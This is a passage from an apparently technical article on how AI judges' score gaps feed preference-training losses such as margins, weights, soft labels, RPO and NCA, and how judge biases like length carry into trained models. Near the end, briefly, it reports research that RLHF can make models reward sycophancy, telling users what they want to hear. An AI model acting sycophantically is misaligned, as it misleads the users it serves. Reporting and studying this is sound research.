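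| Judge | Agrees, 1–5 | Ties, 1–5 | Agrees, 1–10 | Ties, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 38.9% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 61.2% | 27.1% |
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 56.4% | 34.0% |
| EXAONE 3.5 32B | 29.1% | 57.1% | 32.9% | 47.7% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.8% | 51.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.1% | 51.4% | 49.8% | 27.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 34.3% | 33.8% |
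| Qwen3 14B | 40.9% | 47.1% | 49.9% | 30.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.4% | 62.2% | 42.7% | 39.7% |
| Selene 8B | 23.3% | 58.9% | 30.2% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5% | 42.8% | 42.6% | 22.9% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 20.6% | 60.3% | 34.6% | 30.7% |

Moving to the ten-point scale reduced ties for every judge, but the resulting mix of agreement and reversed preferences varied. For Llama 3 70B, ties fell by 15.4 percentage points, while agreement rose by 11.1 points and reversals by 4.3, so the extra steps mostly added real information. For InternLM2.5, ties fell by 35.2 points, split almost evenly between agreement and reversals, which is about what random tie-breaking would produce. A longer scale can therefore turn a tie into a score gap without making the judge better at distinguishing between responses.

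Bunching at the top also makes the steps unequal, because it leaves little room to distinguish a good answer from an excellent one. When testing ratings of single answers, Girrbach and colleagues used only the rejected answers from the binarized version of UltraFeedback, because the scores as a whole were skewed towards the maximum. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports even more bunching with GPT-5-mini, which gave the top mark in 78.9% of its ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. The model was rating its own answers to six benchmarks, including mathematics problems that it mostly solved, so many of those top marks may have been deserved.

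On other tasks, judges avoid the ends of the scale (central tendency). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges clock drawings from a test for cognitive impairment, with a description of each score from 0 to 5. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that human raters had scored 0. Of the 100 drawings that the raters had scored 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet showed the same pattern more strongly. With 30 scored examples in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 52% of the fives correctly, but still only 41% of the zeros.

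Scoring drawings is a different task from rating written answers, but *MAGIC* (2025) reports a similar pattern for essays. Gemma 3 12B's scores clustered near the middle of the range, while human graders used all of it. Where scores cluster therefore seems to depend on the task and the judge.

Central tendency, in which a judge avoids the ends of the scale, shrinks the gaps for the strongest preferences most, so multiplying all the gaps by a constant can't undo it. For example, a pair that deserves scores of 5 and 0 may get 4 and 1, which cuts its gap from 5 to 3, while a pair that deserves 3 and 2 keeps its gap of 1.

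### How the rating prompt changes the scores

Changing a rating prompt doesn't affect score gaps if it raises every score by the same amount, such as half a point. It does affect them if it changes the scores of some answers but not others.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) kept the answers fixed and changed only the instructions around them. Five judges scored the answers from 1 to 5 at temperature zero. Listing the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5 changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores on one benchmark and 46.2% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing the digits with letter grades changed 18.2% of GPT-4o's scores, and replacing them with Roman numerals changed 16.5%. If 23.6% of scores change independently, about 42% of pairs of answers would contain at least one changed score.

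Adding a sample answer to the prompt had a larger effect. When Li and colleagues added one with a score of 5, GPT-4o changed 45.5% of its ratings. Sample answers with scores from 1 to 4 moved several judges' ratings towards the score shown. The judges also tended to favour particular scores under most of these changes. With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half the answers, while GPT-4o favoured a 4.

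These changes don't always make the scores worse. With the descriptions in descending order, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings on the same benchmark rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.58, and a sample answer with full marks gave some of the best correlations in the study. But the changes do mean that two developers who use the same judge on the same answers can get different gaps.

The numbers at the ends of the scale also affect a judge's scores, even when the number of steps stays the same. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had small open models rate the coherence of news summaries on four versions of a five-point scale. Llama-3.1-8B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human ratings on the range from 3 to 7, but only 0.26 on the range from 2 to 6, where it gave most summaries a 4. For Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation was 0.47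 on the range from 1 to 5 and 0.31 on the range from 2 to 6. Shifting every score by the same amount would have left these correlations unchanged, so the new numbers must have altered how the judges ranked the summaries.

In their study of scales, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate the same answers on 13 numeric ranges, then converted the scores to a common scale from 0 to 100. On average, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0–5 range. The average was 19.9% for open-ended tasks, such as writing, and 11.8% for tasks with checkable answers. Few developers would choose some of these ranges. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave a 7.0, equivalent to 80 out of 100, in 58.5% of cases, apparently choosing a round number over the stated maximum. Stronger judges' scores generally changed less. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's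 scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's.

Recent models look better on simpler tasks. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models on rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, using 12 combinations of prompt and scale. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, a judge's average rating differed from the human average by only 0.11 points in a typical setup. Changing the scale alone could shift the average by up to 0.93 points, but mainly because of a scale from −3 to 3, where the judges may have treated zero as "neutral". Without that scale, the toxicity judges' ratings shifted by only 0.07 points on average.

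Errors on individual sentences can cancel in these averages, so the averages are weaker evidence that score gaps are reliable. The typical error on a single sentence was 0.44 points on the finer scales (0–1 and 0–100) and 0.55 points on the coarser ones. Rating a sentence's sentiment is also easier than judging which of two competent answers is better and by how much. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that design choices mattered more for toxicity, the more subjective of their two rating tasks.

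### The limits of direct comparison and the uses of a coarse gap

Direct comparison broke many ties, but it has biases of its own. Girrbach and colleagues note that the verdict can depend on the order of the answers, and that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Separate scores did better in a stricter test by Landesberg, in which judges chose the best of four answers. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% of the possible improvement with separate scores and 12.3% by comparing every pair. For GPT-5 the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%, though on only 40 prompts.

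A verdict that A is better doesn't show how much better. One can ask the judge for the probability that A is better, but this measures the judge's confidence and may be unreliable. In a test on 490 pairs, A was better only 46% of the time when GPT-5 gave a probability between 60% and 80%, and 76% of the time when it gave a probability above 80%.

Separate scores may be good enough to distinguish large differences from small ones, even if they measure neither exactly. When one answer was deliberately unhelpful and the scores differed, the better answer scored higher 98.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% for pairs of ordinary answers. The within-prompt correlation was low in Landesberg's main test but above 0.6 on two other datasets, RewardBench 2 and HelpSteer2.

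Even a rough score gap could improve on ordinary training, which ignores preference strength, if it distinguishes obvious preferences from marginal ones more often than not. GPT-4.1 and UltraFeedback's scores agree on which of two preferences is stronger 75.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which is some evidence that judges agree about strength. But two judges can agree because they share a bias, and agreement about which gap is larger doesn't show that a gap of 4 represents twice the improvement of a gap of 2.

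## Four ways to put the score gap into a training loss

Here m is the score gap, after any rescaling, and z is, as before, the reward difference of the model in training. Developers have used m as a margin subtracted from z, as a loss weight, as the source of a soft label, and as a target for z itself. The table lists each loss and its push, which is the negative of the loss's slope. A positive push widens the reward difference and a negative one narrows it. The developer chooses the positive constants γ and η.

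| Use of the gap | Loss | Push on z | Loss is lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | −log σ(z) | 1 − σ(z) | no finite z |
| Margin | −log σ(z − m) | 1 − σ(z − m) | no finite z |
| Loss weight | −m log σ(z) | m(1 − σ(z)) | no finite z |
| Soft label | −σ(γm) log σ(z) − (1 − σ(γm)) log σ(−z) | σ(γm) − σ(z) | z = γm |
| Gap matching (squared) | ½(z − ηm)² | ηm − z | z = ηm |

All five formulas work for both reward models and DPO.

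### A margin inside the logistic function

According to the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used preference-training library, one of Meta's settings for *Llama 2* turned the human grade "significantly better" into a margin of 1, "better" into 2/3, "slightly better" into 1/3 and "negligibly better / unsure" into 0. The margin shifts the whole loss curve to the right. At z = 1, the plain loss gives a push of 0.27. A margin of 1 raises that push to 0.50, and z has to reach 2 before it falls to 0.27. The push continues to weaken after z passes m but doesn't stop there, so the margin isn't a hard threshold.

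Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, applied the same idea to DPO under the name ODPO and gave it a probabilistic interpretation. The Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to adding random Gumbel noise to both rewards and preferring the answer with the higher total. σ(z) is then the probability that the chosen answer wins, and σ(z − m) is the probability that it wins by more than m. Training with a margin maximises the second probability.

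In ODPO the margin is α × f(score gap), where f is any increasing function and α sets its strength. With α = 0 the method is ordinary DPO. For their main experiments Amini and colleagues set α to 1 and chose the natural logarithm for f. If m is now the unscaled gap, the loss becomes

−log σ(z − log m) = log(1 + m × e^(−z)).

Taking the logarithm of the gap makes the margin negative when the gap is below 1, so the pair gets a smaller push than in plain DPO. At z = 0, a gap of m gives a push of m/(m + 1), which is 0.60 for a gap of 1.5, 0.50 for a gap of 1 and 0.20 for a gap of 0.25.

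In one experiment, Amini and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, with rewards from a sentiment classifier. A negative review got a reward between 0 and 0.5, and a positive one between 1.5 and 2. Two reviews with the same sentiment were therefore at most 0.5 apart, which gives a margin of −0.69 or lower, while reviews with opposite sentiments got a margin between 0 and 0.69. Here log scaling mainly reduced the influence of pairs with little difference in sentiment, and only slightly increased the separation required of the others. They found that training with log scaling reached high rewards with less drift from the reference model than training with the unscaled gap.

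### A weight outside it

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) moved m outside the logarithm and called the result Scaled Bradley–Terry. Annotators rated the preferred answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and these ratings became weights of 1, 2 and 3. A pair with a weight of 3 affects the average loss as much as three copies of it would with a weight of 1, so Wang and colleagues compare the method to sampling strong preferences more often.

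They also point out that a margin assumes the two rewards should differ by at least m, while a weight doesn't. This matters because a judge's scale has no natural relation to a reward model's scale. A margin of 3 means three units of the model's own reward, whereas a weight of 3 only makes the pair count three times as much as a pair with a weight of 1.

A weight can also change the push by more than a margin can, because it can scale the push without limit. The push under a margin never exceeds 1, and the plain loss already gives 0.5 at z = 0, so a margin can at most double it there.

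### A soft label

The plain loss and both of these modifications treat the label "chosen is better" as certain. In Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), Kim and colleagues replace this label with a probability. They assume that the true reward difference between the answers is γm, where m is the score gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would then prefer the chosen answer with probability σ(γm), which MMPO uses as the target. With γ = 1, a gap of 1.5 gives a target of 0.82 and a gap of 0.25 gives a target of 0.56.

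The loss is the cross-entropy between the target σ(γm) and the model's probability σ(z). Its first term, weighted by the target, rewards the model for preferring the chosen answer, and its second term, weighted by the remaining probability, rewards it for preferring the other one. The two terms balance when σ(z) equals σ(γm), so training on the pair raises z when it is below γm and lowers it when it is above.

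Kim and colleagues call γ the rationality coefficient. At γ = 0, every target is 0.5 and the model learns to treat both responses in each pair as equally likely to be preferred. As γ grows without limit, every target approaches 1 and the loss approaches the plain loss. A target of 0.82 is the judge's gap passed through an assumed formula, and a different γ would give a different number. It is therefore not an estimate that 82% of people would agree with the judge.

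### Matching the gap

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) introduced Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), a loss that compares the model's reward difference directly with the score gap by minimising a distance between z and ηm. In earlier DPO runs, NVIDIA's researchers had noticed that some rejected answers were only slightly worse than the chosen ones. DPO kept widening the reward difference anyway, so the policy was "unlearning" good answers.

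The distance that NVIDIA used is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability σ(ηm) and one that does so with probability σ(z):

σ(ηm) log(σ(ηm)/σ(z)) + (1 − σ(ηm)) log((1 − σ(ηm))/(1 − σ(z))).

This looks different from the soft-label loss but trains the model in the same way. Splitting each logarithm of a fraction into two gives

[−σ(ηm) log σ(z) − (1 − σ(ηm)) log(1 − σ(z))] + [σ(ηm) log σ(ηm) + (1 − σ(ηm)) log(1 − σ(ηm))].

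Since 1 − σ(z) equals σ(−z), the first bracket is the soft-label loss with γ = η. The second bracket doesn't contain z, so it has no effect on the gradient. Both methods therefore give a push of σ(ηm) − σ(z), which DPO multiplies by β when applying it to the log probabilities. Only the reported loss differs. For a target gap of 1.5, RPO's loss falls to 0 at the optimum, while MMPO's falls to about 0.47, the entropy of the soft label.

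*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generalises this loss and shows that several other methods are special cases with different targets. Ordinary DPO is gap matching with an infinite target for every pair. A version of DPO that assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong has one finite target for all pairs. If the chance of a wrong label is 10%, for example, the target gap is log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a variant meant to prevent overfitting, also gives all pairs the same finite target but uses a squared distance. A finite constant target can keep the gap from growing without limit, but it contains no information about how strong each preference is.

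Sun and colleagues also cover a squared distance between z and the individual score gap. It has the same optimum as the coin version but treats large gaps very differently. If the target is 5 and z has reached 3, the squared distance gives a push of 2, while the coin version gives only 0.04 because σ(3) and σ(5) are both close to 1. The coin version therefore enforces the difference between a gap of 0 and one of 2 far more strictly than the difference between 3 and 5. Its push also never exceeds 1, whereas with a squared distance a single pair with a very large gap can dominate an update.

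### Two pairs compared

The table shows the push on two pairs, one with a gap of 1.5 and one with a gap of 0.25, with γ and η set to 1. It gives values at z = 0, where DPO starts for every pair because the policy and the reference model are identical, and at z = 2, later in training.

| Loss | Gap 1.5, z = 0 | Gap 0.25, z = 0 | Gap 1.5, z = 2 | Gap 0.25, z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
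| Margin | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Loss weight | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Soft label, or RPO | 0.32 | 0.06 | −0.06 | −0.32 |
| Squared matching | 1.50 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.75 |

At the start of training, the margin changes the balance between the pairs least. With a margin, the strong preference gets about 1.5 times the push of the weak one, compared with 6 times with a weight and about 5 times with a soft label. The margin also increases both pushes, while the weight and the soft label make the weak preference's push much smaller than in plain training.

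By z = 2, the losses also differ in direction. The plain, margin and weighted losses still widen both reward differences. The soft-label loss narrows both, most strongly for the weak preference, whose reward difference is now eight times its target. Squared matching does the same, but more strongly.

With a margin or a weight, the loss has no finite optimum on a pair that nothing else in the data contradicts, so z keeps growing for as long as training continues. Strong preferences can still end up with a larger z than weak ones. Once z is well above m, the push is approximately e^m × e^(−z) under a margin and m × e^(−z) under a weight. If the two pairs trained independently for the same long time, their reward differences would end up 1.25 apart under the margin, which is the difference between the gaps, and about 1.8 apart under the weight, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the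 gaps. Late in training, a weight of m therefore acts like a margin of log m, the scaling that Amini and colleagues chose.

The size of z then depends on when training stops. With a soft label or gap matching, the scores determine its size, at least in the ideal case where the model can fit every pair. In DPO, if z equals ηm for every pair of possible answers, the policy is exactly the one that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty, where the reward is η times the judge's score.

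Repeated rounds of training can move the policy past this point. NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO and used the model from each round as the reference for the next, which resets z to 0 at the start of each round. A pair that appeared in all three rounds and reached its target each time would end with a log ratio, relative to the original model, three times what one round would produce.

### When strong and weak preferences conflict

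Real models can't fit every pair separately, because they apply what they learn from one pair to others. Suppose that in each of 100 pairs, the two answers differ only in whether they use technical terms. In 73 pairs the judge slightly prefers the technical answer, with a gap of 0.25. In the other 27 it strongly prefers the plain-language answer, with a gap of 1.5. A model that can't tell the two groups of prompts apart has to use the same reward difference for both. The table shows the reward difference that minimizes each loss, with γ and η again set to 1.

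| Loss | Best reward difference for technical terms |
|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 |
| Margin | 0.9 |
| Loss weight | −0.8 |
| Soft label, or RPO | −0.2 |
| Squared matching | −0.2 |

The plain loss counts every preference equally, so technical terms win 73 to 27. Weighting by the gap gives totals of 18.25 for technical terms and 40.5 against them, so they lose. Squared matching uses the average gap, which is −0.22, and the soft label gives a result close to that.

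The margin hardly changes the result of the plain loss, and no increase in the 27 larger gaps would reverse it. At z = 0 every pair has a push between 0.5 and 1, so a majority of more than two thirds always wins, however weak its preferences are. Log scaling can reverse the result because it gives the weak pairs negative margins. With these numbers, it would make the best value of z about −0.1.

The example applies to Whitfill and Slocum's case of the dangerous medical error. If a model has to trade that error against small improvements elsewhere, weighting the loss by the score gap or matching the gap can let a few important improvements outweigh many trivial ones. An ordinary margin does so only when the vote is fairly close. Whether the outcome is right depends on whether the judge's gap of 1.5 represents six times as much improvement as its gap of 0.25.

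### Using the ratings of every answer

The methods so far use two answers to each prompt, although UltraFeedback has four. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, proposed two losses that use all the ratings. InfoNCA turns the scores of all K answers into soft labels that add up to 1. The label for answer i is

w_i = e^(s_i/α) / (e^(s_1/α) + … + e^(s_K/α)),

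where s_i is the judge's score and α is a positive constant, the temperature. The model's implicit rewards go through the same kind of formula, without α, to give its predicted share for each answer. The loss is the cross-entropy between labels and predictions, and the push on each answer's implicit reward is its label minus its predicted share.

The four aspect means from the vitamin D illustration show how this differs from training on a single pair. All implicit rewards start at zero, so each predicted share starts at 0.25. The numbers below use α = 1 and leave β inside the implicit reward.

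| Answer | Aspect mean | Label | InfoNCA's first push | NCA's best implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.50 | 0.11 | −0.14 | −0.79 |
| B | 4.50 | 0.31 | +0.06 | +0.21 |
| C | 4.75 | 0.39 | +0.14 | +0.46 |
| D | 4.00 | 0.19 | −0.06 | −0.29 |

InfoNCA raises the rewards of both C and the second-best answer, B. In a binarized dataset, B has a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected answer, and DPO would then push its reward down. A lower temperature brings InfoNCA closer to that behaviour. At α = 0.1, C's label rises to 0.92 and B's falls to 0.08.

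With two answers, the better one's label is σ(m/α), so InfoNCA becomes the soft-label loss with γ = 1/α. As α approaches zero, the label approaches 1 and, as Chen and colleagues show, the loss becomes ordinary DPO. Sun and colleagues' version of RPO for several answers extends the coin distance to more than two outcomes. It has the same push as InfoNCA when η = 1/α.

InfoNCA and DPO also both depend only on differences between rewards, so the loss can fall while every answer in the data becomes less likely, provided the probability of the worse answers falls faster. NVIDIA saw this during its DPO runs, even when the chosen answers were good. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation likewise describes DPO as typically lowering the probability of rejected answers rather than raising that of chosen ones.

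Chen and colleagues designed their second loss, NCA, to prevent this. For each answer it adds two terms,

−w_i log σ(r_i) − (1/K) log σ(−r_i),

where r_i is the implicit reward. The first term raises the reward in proportion to the answer's label, and the second lowers it by the same rule for every answer. They balance at r_i = log(K × w_i), which gives the last column of the table. The differences between those values are still the judge's gaps, such as 1.25 between C and A, but NCA also fixes their level. The best answer's label can't be less than 1/K, so its ideal implicit reward is never negative, and the policy has no reason to make it less likely than the reference model did.

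### Units and scaling constants

A judge can express the same preference, a gap of half the available range, as 2 points on a scale from 1 to 5, 4.5 points on a scale from 1 to 10 or 50 points on a scale from 0 to 100. With γ = 1, the soft labels would be 0.88, 0.989 and practically 1. On the longest scale, almost every pair with a visible gap would get a label close to 1, so training would be nearly the same as with hard labels. Kim and colleagues chose γ by accuracy on validation data, so their value is specific to their judge and scale.

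Margins have a similar problem, because their effect depends on the scale of the gaps. Cui and colleagues rescaled UltraRM's margins to between 0 and 1, so at z = 0 the push ranged from 0.50 to 0.73. With raw gaps on a ten-point scale, the push at the same point would be 0.993 for a gap of 5 and 0.9999 for a gap of 9, so the model would treat the two almost identically until z got close to 5. Human grades are no easier to convert into margins. The strongest grade gets a margin of 1 in the setting that Hugging Face documents for *Llama 2*, but Wang and colleagues gave it a margin of 3 when they tested the same loss.

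In DPO, the effect of the gap's scale also depends on β. Since z is β times the difference between two log ratios, matching a gap of 1.5 at β = 0.1 requires a difference of 15. This means the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected one's must be about 3.3 million times what it was under the reference model. Over answers of several hundred words, that is a modest change per word. At β = 0.01, the required difference is 150. The optimum depends only on the ratio of η to β, so NVIDIA could fix η at 1 and tune only β. It tried values from 0.001 to 1, which changes the required difference for a given score gap by a factor of a thousand.

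A weight is much less sensitive to the unit. Multiplying every weight by ten has the same effect in simple gradient descent as multiplying the learning rate by ten, and the optimisers in common use largely cancel it. But the position of zero matters, because adding a constant to every gap changes the ratios between the weights. If the smallest gap is 0.25 and the largest is 4, the strongest preference counts 16 times as much as the weakest. Adding 1 to every gap reduces that ratio to 4. Wang and colleagues' grades of 1, 2 and 3 make a "much better" pair count three times as much as a "slightly better" one, and numbering the grades from 2 to 4 would have reduced that ratio to 2.

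### Ties and reversed gaps

The losses differ most clearly when the judge gives both answers the same score. If the gap is used as a margin, a gap of zero leaves the plain loss, so the model still learns that the chosen answer is better. If the gap is used as a weight, the pair has no effect on training. A soft label becomes 0.5 and gap matching sets a target of zero, so both methods train the model to give the two answers the same reward.

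The best way to treat a tied pair depends on why the scores are equal. If the pair got its label at random, a margin trains the model on noise, while a weight removes the pair. If the answers are equally good, a target of zero is correct. But in Landesberg's tests, GPT-5 could tell apart most of the answers it had scored equally. In those cases, a soft label would teach the model to ignore real differences. A margin can keep those differences if the developer takes the label from a direct comparison and the gap from separate scores.

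People who rate answers one at a time also give some pairs the same score even though they prefer one of the answers. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate the helpfulness of two answers and then compare them. When the scores were equal, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. The researchers reported that early attempts to turn rating differences into preference labels gave comparatively weak reward models, and suggested that people judge answers differently when they rate them individually.

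Developers often remove ties before training. Amini and colleagues used only pairs of answers with different scores, because their method takes the logarithm of the score gap, which is undefined at zero. Wang and colleagues dropped the 22% of their examples in which the annotators' average preference rounded to zero. These zeros reflected disagreement among the annotators rather than agreement that the answers were equal.

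Gaps can have the wrong sign when a developer relabels pairs but keeps the old scores, as in the PairRM example. A negative margin only weakens the push towards the new label. A soft label below 0.5 reverses the preference but still gives z a finite target. A negative weight is dangerous because it drives z downwards without limit, and the push grows towards the full size of the weight as z falls. A developer who uses weights should therefore check that every gap is positive.

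### Where the gaps came from

Several of these methods originally used score gaps that didn't come from an AI judge. Meta used human grades, as did Wang and colleagues. Amini and colleagues used trained classifiers for sentiment and toxicity, and human ratings on a seven-point scale for summaries. An AI judge's gap can be used in these losses without changing the formulas, but the experiments didn't test one.

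Some early examples with an AI judge used the UltraFeedback ratings. Cui and colleagues turned these GPT-4 scores into margins for training the reward model UltraRM. Chen and colleagues used the ratings in two policy losses, InfoNCA and NCA. Kim and colleagues later used them in MMPO to train both policies and reward models. They also tested gaps from votes on Reddit posts.

NVIDIA first used a language model to compare two answers twice, once in each order, and kept the pair only if the verdicts agreed. The verdicts showed which answer was better but not by how much. NVIDIA switched to its own trained reward model after finding that the model picked the better answer in 87% of a set of difficult test pairs, compared with 54% for the AI judge. Because the reward model scores each answer, the switch also provided the gaps for RPO. The reward model was trained on about 10,000 human-annotated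 examples to predict ratings of helpfulness and other qualities, so its gaps came indirectly from human scores.

A reward model trained only on binary labels can supply a gap. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) first trains a standard reward model, then uses its reward differences to adjust the strength of each pair's DPO signal. But such a model shares the Bradley–Terry model's weakness of treating consistent preferences as important ones.

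### Support in software and current recipes

Using a score gap as a margin can take one line of code. In April 2025, the example in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* guide for TRL subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and stored the result in a column named "margin". TRL then subtracted that number from the reward difference. EasyDeL, another training library, also subtracts the margin from the reward difference whenever the data include one.

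The TRL example didn't rescale the scores. A developer who applied it to UltraFeedback's overall scores would get margins of up to 9, while UltraRM's largest margin is 1. By August 2026, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* guide no longer included the example. The guide presents only the plain loss and includes sample code for filtering out ties. Other TRL documentation still describes the margin column, now with fixed values for Meta's four verbal grades.

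TRL has less support for score gaps in DPO. Its August 2026 documentation lists more than a dozen losses but describes none of them as taking a score gap for each pair. Some have a margin or an assumed rate of wrong labels, but use one fixed value for the whole dataset. The list includes NCA only in its pairwise form, which uses the winner of each pair but not the size of the gap. A developer who wants to use ODPO, MMPO or RPO therefore has to modify the loss.

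The standard examples for both reward models and DPO use a binarized UltraFeedback with plain losses, so GPT-4's scores affect only which answer is chosen. The Zephyr recipe did the same, and Chen and colleagues object that it discards two of the four answers and all the ratings.

Sun and colleagues at NVIDIA recommend keeping the gap. If a strong reward model is available, they advise running RPO over several rounds on answers the current policy has just written. If a developer has enough human labellers, they advise running it on a new preference dataset each round. In their experiments, they found little difference between well-tuned RPO and DPO on a fixed dataset, so their advice doesn't rest on a large advantage from the gap alone.

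Reinforcement learning on numerical scores keeps the gap without any of these losses. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, for example, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's score with the average of the others, so an answer that beats that average by more gets a larger update. Sun and colleagues prove that RPO with a squared distance has the same gradient as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out when the answers come from the current policy. NVIDIA used REINFORCE Leave-One-Out to train Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct. Score gaps are therefore more common in training than the list of DPO losses suggests, although NVIDIA's came from a reward model and not directly from an AI judge's ratings.

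## How a judge's bias passes from the score gap into the trained model

Suppose a judge rates two answers to the same prompt. Let G be the first answer's score minus the second's, before either has become the chosen one. We can split G into three parts:

G = Δq + bΔφ + noise.

Δq is the difference in quality, and Δφ is the difference in a surface feature such as length. The judge's bias, b, is the number of points the judge adds per unit of that feature at equal quality. The first answer becomes the chosen one if G is positive, and the second does if it is negative. The score gap used in training is the absolute value of G, so it mixes the bias with the difference in quality.

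The phrase "when quality is the same" matters because a longer answer often contains more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) separates an answer's "desirability", such as its correctness and consistency, from the amount of information in it, which grows with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. But an answer pasted three times in a row usually lost to the original. Some of a judge's apparent length bias is therefore a response to content. If longer answers are better on average, even a judge with b = 0 will tend to choose them, so a dataset with longer chosen answers doesn't prove that the judge is biased.

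### What each loss passes on

A binary label keeps only the sign of G, so the bias can affect it only by reversing the choice. This happens when the worse answer's advantage in length outweighs its deficit in quality. Once the choice is reversed, the label is the same whether padding raised the worse answer's score by half a point or by five.

Over many pairs, however, a model can learn from the labels how the judge trades length against quality. If b = 0.5, the judge is evenly split when one answer is a unit longer and the other is half a unit better. A reward model trained on enough pairs near that point can learn this trade-off from how often the judge picks each answer. In an example with a different bias, *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences from Gemma, Google's open language model, which judged answers under a written constitution that discourages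 sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The fitted reward for sycophancy was still positive.

How often one response beats another can also convey the strength of a preference. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study prompts in which a user states a false belief. They prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model and with unlimited data, the average reward for agreeing exceeds the average reward for correcting the user exactly when the average log-odds of preferring agreement are positive. Suppose agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten such comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds are then about −0.09, so the learned reward favours correction on average, and one strong preference outweighs nine weak ones even though the data contain no score gaps. In practice, a reward model has to infer these frequencies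 from similar pairs.

When the score gap sets a margin or a weight, the judge's bias term, bΔφ, affects how strongly training favors the chosen answer as well as which answer is chosen. If padding increases an answer's lead, training favors that answer more strongly.

Gap matching trains the model to reproduce bΔφ itself. With enough pairs, the noise averages out but the bias doesn't, because the model's input shows which answer is longer. If the reward is linear in quality and length, the squared matching loss is lowest when its weights are η on quality and ηb on length, which means the model has learned the judge's bias exactly.

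Length can also affect DPO training even when the judge is unbiased. The implicit reward sums the log ratios of all the tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer, so length can affect the reward difference, as Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200. If training raises every token's log ratio by 0.05, then at β = 0.1 the reward difference grows by 1, even though the policy has not learned to favor the chosen answer's tokens over the rejected one's. One of their methods prevents this by dividing each answer's total log ratio by its length.

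### A case where bias and quality grow together

In this example with invented numbers, Δq and Δφ are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1, b is 0.5, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of G is then 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Without the noise, length would reverse the judge's choice in about 15% of pairs.

At the start of DPO training, z is zero for every pair, so the plain loss gives every pair the same push whatever its score gap. (*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) makes this point about an iterated form of DPO, in which it holds again at the start of each round.) The first update therefore strengthens a feature roughly in proportion to the chosen answers' average lead in it. For normally distributed differences, that lead is

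√(2/π) × covariance with G / standard deviation of G.

The covariance with G is 1 for quality and 0.5 for length. The chosen answers therefore lead by 0.65 in quality and 0.33 in length.

If we weight each pair by its score gap, the average lead becomes the covariance with G divided by the average gap of 0.98. The lead in quality rises to 1.02 and the lead in length to 0.51. Both grow by a factor of π/2, or about 1.57. The bias is larger in absolute terms, but the lead in length is still half the lead in quality.

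The ratio also stays the same with further training, however the score gap is used. The combination Δφ − 0.5Δq is uncorrelated with G and, because everything here is normally distributed, also independent of it. Rewarding this combination would only add random variation to z, which makes all the losses in the previous section worse on average because they are convex in z. The best linear reward must therefore value length at half the rate of quality, whether the score gap serves as a margin, a weight, a soft label or a target, or isn't used at all.

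The losses do learn rewards of different sizes. Squared matching with η = 1 learns a reward of 1 per unit of quality and 0.5 per unit of length. The plain loss learns about 3.5 and 1.75, and these values would rise if the judge's choices were less noisy. A larger reward for length does not by itself show that one method is more biased than another, because a change in β can cancel a change in the scale of all rewards. The meaningful comparison is the ratio of the length reward to the quality reward.

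### When the bias grows relative to quality

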